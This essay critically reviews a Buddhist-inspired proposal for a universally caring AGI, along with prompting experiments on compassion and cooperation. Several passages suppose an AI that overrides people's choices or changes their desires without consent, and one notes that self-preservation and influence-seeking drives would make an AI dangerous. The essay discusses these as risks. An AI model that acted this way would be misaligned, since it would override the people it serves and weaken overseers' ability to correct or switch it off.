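In 2025 Doctor, Witkowski and Levin posted *Selves as Perspectives* with Colognese, the centre's alignment researcher, and a new co-author, Ishihara. Their view of selves as perspectives draws on Buddhist theories of knowledge. According to the paper, perspectives differ in their objects, which include features of the physical world and the contents of a "putative space of patterns". Some of these patterns have enough agency to count as minds.

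The earlier papers described a self as a process that keeps itself going. If only objects distinguish one self from another, two perspectives with exactly the same objects are one self. People hardly ever share all their objects, but software might. Two copies of a model that received identical input would seem to be one self, and would become two when their inputs diverged. This gives a clear meaning to the authors' claim that such agents are shareable.

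The new definition also loosens the connection with biology. Organisms build themselves and then outgrow what they have built, and the authors think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, could skip these cycles "at crucial junctures". That avoids the problem that machines do not produce themselves. But it also gives up the group's main explanation of where care comes from, that living things have to keep closing gaps to stay alive. An agent could have a perspective on a flooded village without wanting to help. The authors say that the resulting agents are "in principle capable" of universal care, which is a weaker claim than saying they would tend to care.

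### Objections from AI alignment

Doctor's 2024 essay describes the AI this work is meant to lead to, a bodhisattva-like AGI with two key features. One is universal compassion, a commitment to the immediate needs and long-term flourishing of all beings. The other is radical cognitive expansion, the constant pursuit of knowledge and ability in order to relieve suffering.

Many AI safety researchers accept philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They worry about an AI that is brilliant but indifferent to people. *Superintelligence Alignment Proposal*, an online forum post, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that such a system would neither love nor hate people but could use their atoms for something else. The post proposes to prevent this by giving a superintelligence a sense of self that includes all life. The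 Center for the Study of Apparent Selves seeks the same concern for everyone, mostly by weakening the self instead of enlarging it.

The group comes closest to answering the thesis when it compares the bodhisattva with a would-be tyrant and with Māra, whose aims, it claims, demand less intelligence. Its own model gives reason to doubt this. Doctor and colleagues say that reducing stress can be generalised to optimising for "any well-defined goal". An AI that wants to fill the world with paper clips completes the SCI loop when it perceives too few paper clips, is concerned about this and works to put it right.

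The Center has a better answer if it treats the vow as something to build in, and the 2022 paper does call the vow a design principle and recommend creating only beings with a large capacity for compassion. To give this answer, the Center would have to accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with high intelligence. Universal care could then go with it too, but the Center would have to give up the hope that AI systems will become kind simply by becoming more intelligent.

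Beings' needs conflict. Suppose Ana's stress is 10 and Ben's and Cho's are 4 each, and an AI has time either to bring Ana down to 6 or to bring Ben and Cho down to 1 each. An AI that minimises total stress would help Ben and Cho, because that leaves a total of 12 rather than 14, while an AI that puts the worst-off first would help Ana. Both are impartial, so impartial care cannot settle which is right. Defining stress as the distance from what someone wants would create another problem, because people with extravagant wishes would have the most stress.

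Doctor says a bodhisattva-like AI would give no "ultimate priority" to particular beings. This rules out favouritism but does not determine which of these policies the AI should follow. The group could reply that wider concern reveals solutions that serve everyone, and that many conflicts come from people's mistaken ideas about themselves and their interests. That must be true of some conflicts, but it does not help when two patients need the same donated kidney or a wolf needs to eat a deer. Doctor rejected human values as a target because they are inconsistent, but the needs of all sentient beings are at least as hard to reconcile.

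**An AI that cares for everyone might override people.** The bodhisattva wishes for beings to have whatever makes them flourish, which may differ from what they ask for. A caring AI might, for example, hide a smoker's cigarettes. Worse, because stress is defined as the gap between what people have and what they want, an AI could reduce it by changing what they want. Buddhists themselves recommend reducing one's cravings, but a monk chooses to work on his own desires, while an AI could change the desires of people who never agreed to it.

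The group's best defence is the 2023 paper's default of mutual respect, together with the bodhisattva's promise to know each being's own needs and desires. The group could add that people find it stressful to be overruled, so a caring AI would count that stress against interfering. But a large enough expected benefit could still outweigh it. A firm right to refuse help would have to be a separate rule, as would a human right to correct or switch off the system. The right to correct or switch off the system is hard to combine with a partnership in which neither side is subservient, but it would matter a great deal for an AI whose second key feature is to keep expanding its own abilities.

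**No procedure exists for training an AI to care universally.** The comparison between stress and loss functions explains how a machine could have a goal, but it does not supply a loss function for universal care. A developer would have to decide which beings count, how to measure their stress and over what period, how to combine the measurements, and what the system should do when it is unsure. Doctor and colleagues call building agents capable of the vow "a profound challenge", and in a 2024 essay Doctor leaves the mathematical and practical work to a wider effort across disciplines. Other researchers have started with the simpler step of putting contemplative ideas into the prompts of existing models.

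## How has the proposal been received, and what evidence bears on it?

The group's ideas have spread mainly among people already interested in both Buddhism and AI. These readers tend to adopt the definitions of stress and care without examining the argument linking care to intelligence, and few people have published detailed criticism of that argument.

Some of the audience comes to the proposal through Levin's reputation. Headless Deep Dive's ten-minute podcast episode *Care As A Driver of Intelligence* presents the 2022 thesis as Levin's own and ranks the paper among the most "mind blowing" papers. It also credits the paper with introducing the cognitive light cone, a concept Levin had published three years earlier.

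In *Engineering Compassion*, Sullberg, a systems designer in Portland, Oregon, adopts the paper's definitions and equates stress with prediction error, the mismatch between what a system expects and what it encounters. This gives engineers a quantity they know how to compute, and it connects the group's vocabulary to active inference, a theory on which brains and other systems keep such mismatches small by revising their expectations or acting on the world. But predicting something is different from wanting it. A prisoner who fully expects another year in his cell makes no prediction error, and he still wants to leave. Active inference theorists respond by treating goals as a kind of prediction, so that at some level the prisoner "expects" to be free. Stress then equals prediction error by definition, and someone still has to decide which expectations count as goals.

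Sullberg adds a list of ways a system can look compassionate but fail. It may fixate on one outcome, like a chatbot that flatters users to keep their attention. It may care about too few beings, or not notice that someone is suffering. He therefore wants a system that responds to stress without making its own stability depend on relieving it, recognizes the needs of beings unlike itself, and excludes no class of beings in advance. The last requirement is easier to implement than an infinite care cone, because it is only a starting assumption about whose stress might count.

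Some Buddhists doubt the whole project. A reader of Sullberg's essay replied that compassion begins as an intention, and that the project has little to do with the Dharma, the Buddha's teaching. In *Emptiness and Emerging AI*, Scammell describes related doubts at a 2025 London symposium of 30 AI researchers, Buddhist teachers and practitioners. One speaker argued that AI lacks the "knowing and clear" mind in which human thoughts arise. Scammell also recalls Thupten Jinpa, a Tibetan Buddhist scholar, warning against ever attributing sentience to a machine, in case this undermines the importance of human sentience. The centre, by contrast, wants people to treat some machines as partners with moral standing. Scammell's account does not mention the centre, although four of the speakers had built on its work.

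### Prompting a model to be compassionate

Those four helped write a proposal called Contemplative AI. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) propose four principles for AI: mindfulness, or continuously monitoring one's own processes; emptiness, which here means holding beliefs and goals provisionally; non-duality, or seeing no hard boundary between self and others; and boundless care for the flourishing of all beings. They base the fourth principle on the 2022 paper and thank Doctor for comments on their manuscript, so their work is separate from the centre's but not wholly independent of it.

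They also give care a mathematical form, which the 2022 paper lacked:

F = ∫ q(s, w, u) ln [ q(s, w, u) ÷ ( p(o | s, w, γ) p(s, w | u) p(u) ) ] ds dw du

Here s stands for the AI's own states, w for others' well-being, u for the AI's possible courses of action and o for what it observes. The function q is the AI's current estimate of s, w and u, and p is its model of how all four are related. F, the free energy, is small when the estimate fits both the model and the observations. The number γ sets the AI's confidence in signs of others' well-being, and Laukkonen and colleagues would set it high for signs of distress.

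A high γ makes a system attentive to distress but not necessarily kind, since a torturer also attends closely to distress. Whether the system acts kindly depends on p(s, w | u), the outcomes it expects from each course of action, because active-inference systems act to make their expectations come true. The equation doesn't specify those outcomes, so a designer would have to write everyone's flourishing into that term.

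Laukkonen and colleagues suggest building the principles into a model's architecture, training or written constitution, but in their experiments they simply added them to prompts. In the first experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful requests on subjects such as violent crime, self-harm and defamation. It answered each request unaltered and then again under each of six prompts. The boundless-care prompt, for example, told it to treat every being's suffering as its own "signal of misalignment". A reflection prompt told it to consider its biases, the harms that might follow and the limits of its knowledge first. GPT-4o then graded the answers out of 100.

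| Prompt | Mean score | Gain over the plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 (not statistically significant) |
| Reflection on assumptions | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

The reported effect size for the combined prompt is d = 0.96, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, here about 15.3 divided by 16. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average answer under the combined prompt would score higher than about 83% of the plain answers.

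It is less clear that the answers became much safer. Harmfulness counted for 20% of the grade, while depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance together counted for 40%, and the prompts asked for much the same qualities. A rise of 38 points on those three criteria would produce the whole gain even if no answer became less harmful. In one published example, a user wanted psychological tricks to stop a girlfriend from leaving. Without a special prompt, the model refused and suggested an honest conversation. With the combined prompt, it also advised against manipulation and added that relationships are impermanent, which made the answer warmer but no safer. The prompt made a real difference when a user asked for the easiest way to impugn someone's character. The model recommended respectful dialogue instead of explaining how to do it, as it had without the prompt.

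The experiment also didn't test an ordinary instruction to be kind and careful, which would have separated the effect of the Buddhist ideas from the effect of asking for care at all. The reflection prompt comes closest, since any safety engineer might have written most of it. The boundless care prompt scored only 2.8 points higher. With 100 answers per prompt and a spread of about 15 points, chance could easily produce that gap if the answers are treated as separate samples, as in the published analysis.

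Emptiness did worst of the six. Its prompt told the model to treat directives as guidelines "rather than fixed imperatives", which may have made the model less likely to refuse requests as well as less dogmatic. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that emptiness and non-duality may not make a system benevolent unless it also has care. This fits the reading of the bodhisattva path in which concern for others comes from the vow, and insight into no-self only removes favouritism.

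### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The second experiment used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none. A player always scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

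GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, played 50 games of ten rounds against opponents that cooperated at various rates. The contemplative prompts made it cooperate more, though it did so more cautiously with the emptiness and mindfulness prompts. Most of the prompts also raised the two players' joint score, which Laukkonen and colleagues take as a sign that the model became more prosocial without becoming naive.

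The joint score cannot show this because, with the payoffs above, it rises whenever the model cooperates instead of defecting, from 2 to 5 against a defector and from 5 to 6 against a cooperator. Cooperating with a defector is naive in this game, since the model's own score drops from 1 to 0 and its opponent gets all 5 points.

The reported effect size (d) for cooperation is above 7, which is almost never seen in studies of people. If one prompt led to cooperation in 20% of rounds and another in 90%, and the rate typically varied by 10 percentage points from game to game, d would be 70 divided by 10, or 7. Repeated runs of one model under one instruction can vary very little, so a large d may mean only that the model followed the instruction consistently.

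Instructions without Buddhist ideas can also change how a model plays games. Phelps et al. (2025) told three versions of GPT-3.5 to be altruistic, cooperative, selfish or competitive. Models told to be altruistic or cooperative cooperated more than those told to be selfish or competitive, with an uninstructed control in between, and they adjusted to their opponent's behaviour in repeated games. Laukkonen and colleagues would need to show that boundless care has an effect that a one-word instruction to be altruistic does not.

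Prompting shows how a model behaves when someone asks it to care. The group defines care by the effort an agent makes, so a better test would remove the prompt, make helping require more effort, and check whether the model still helped. Neither experiment measured problem-solving ability, so the results neither support nor weaken the claim that care drives intelligence.

### Sharing stress in a simulated tissue

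One simulation does support Levin's view that stress can bind many small agents into a more capable whole. Shreesha and Levin (2024) modelled tissues whose cells have to arrange themselves into a target shape. Tissues whose cells shared their stress reached the target faster than tissues whose cells did not, and the sharing also influenced what distant cells did later.

However, the cells were all working towards the same shape, so the simulation gives little guidance about people or machines whose aims conflict. Shreesha and Levin also found that an observer could not infer the tissue's goal from its stress. Similarly, an AI using the group's proposed stress-sharing protocols may detect that people are distressed without being able to tell what they need.

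### Does care need a body that can die?

Doctor and colleagues hold that moral standing does not depend on what a being is made of. A rival view is that an agent can care only if it can come to harm. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* cites the 2022 paper but derives care from mortality. In its account, an agent that must spend energy to stay out of a terminal state, from which no action leads anywhere else, has things that matter to it now rather than later. More influence over its own future improves its chance of staying out. The agent cannot last forever, but its striving can continue through others, which gives it a reason to help them.

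The early steps supply a reason for caring, which the SCI loop lacks, but the last step is much weaker. A cuckoo chick is as mortal as any other bird, yet it pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. Vulnerability gives an agent a reason to help those it depends on, whereas a bodhisattva also helps beings who can do nothing in return. Designing an AI to preserve itself and maximise its influence would also give it the motives that many alignment researchers fear.

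A program can have a terminal state, and the embodiment paper describes plans to study such agents in simulations. But reaching that state is usually reversible for a program, because someone can restore a backup. Supporters of both views could accept a caring machine made of silicon and still disagree about whether it needed to be at risk of permanent loss. The planned simulations could help answer this question if they compared mortal agents with agents that have the same goals and a backup.

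Krašovec (2025), in *AI as a Buddhist Self-Overcoming Technique in Another Medium*, draws on Levin's work and reaches a third position. Krašovec argues that all living intelligence involves desire and attachment, while a machine could lay them aside and might therefore be better suited to awakening than people are. But such a "machine Buddhism" would leave out compassion, because the machine would have no emotional involvement in the world. Krašovec considers easing suffering irrelevant to the design of machine intelligence, since machines do not suffer. This overlooks the people and animals a machine affects, who can suffer whether or not the machine does.

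Krašovec also counts being "evaluative", or not indifferent to the world, as a mark of intelligence. A system that evaluates prefers some states to others, which is close to the group's most minimal sense of care. Krašovec and the group disagree mainly about compassion. Krašovec's position is a useful warning on this point, because a system could have preferences without any concern for others.

### Powerful AI without universal care

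The 2022 hypothesis that superintelligence requires care faces a harder test now than when the group proposed it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproved since 1859. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

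Claude produced the proof without a mortal body, and the problem did not require concern for all sentient beings. Chis-Ciure and Levin measure intelligence by comparing an agent's search with a random one. By that measure, Claude showed very high intelligence, because random moves would almost never produce such a proof.

The result does not refute the hypothesis outright, because mathematics is one domain and the group was writing about superintelligence in general. Anthropic also trains Claude to have ethical values, so it can't serve as an example of a mind without care. But there is no evidence that those values produced the proof. One could say that Claude cared about each gap in the proof, in the thin sense that a thermostat cares about a cold room. That would save the hypothesis, but only because every goal-directed system cares in that sense, and the hypothesis would no longer have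 anything to do with the bodhisattva. Sullberg, who is sympathetic to the group, accepts that large language models became capable without care, which he thinks had always accompanied intelligence before. He wants designers to join the two again.

A defender of the group could reply that Claude did not work alone. Doctor and colleagues suggested treating an AI and its maintainer as a single system. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced" its human partner near the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Perhaps people supplied the care and Claude supplied much of the intelligence. That is a fair description of how people use AI, but it makes the group's hypothesis very hard to test, because every machine has someone behind it who cares about something. It also weakens the case for a bodhisattva AI.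 If people can supply the care, the machine does not need any of its own, and the important question is what those people care about.

### Can training produce a lasting commitment?

The vow could still be worth building into AI for safety, even if it did not make AI more intelligent. That depends on whether training a model to express a commitment changes how it behaves in other situations.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) reported some encouraging results from experiments on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the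 test improved its results there but not on separate audits.

This finding gives the group some support, because a vow resembles the more general kind of training. A vow gives an agent a purpose and a reason for it, and leaves the agent to work out what to do in each case. The finding also suggests that developers should not try to produce a bodhisattva by rewarding a list of kind acts.

Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful. Lindsey works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model might therefore speak movingly about all sentient beings in conversation but ignore them during a long task on a computer. Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey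 tested the bodhisattva vow or any other commitment to universal care. To test the vow, researchers would have to train a model on it and then observe the model in situations where nobody mentions compassion and helping interferes with its assigned task.
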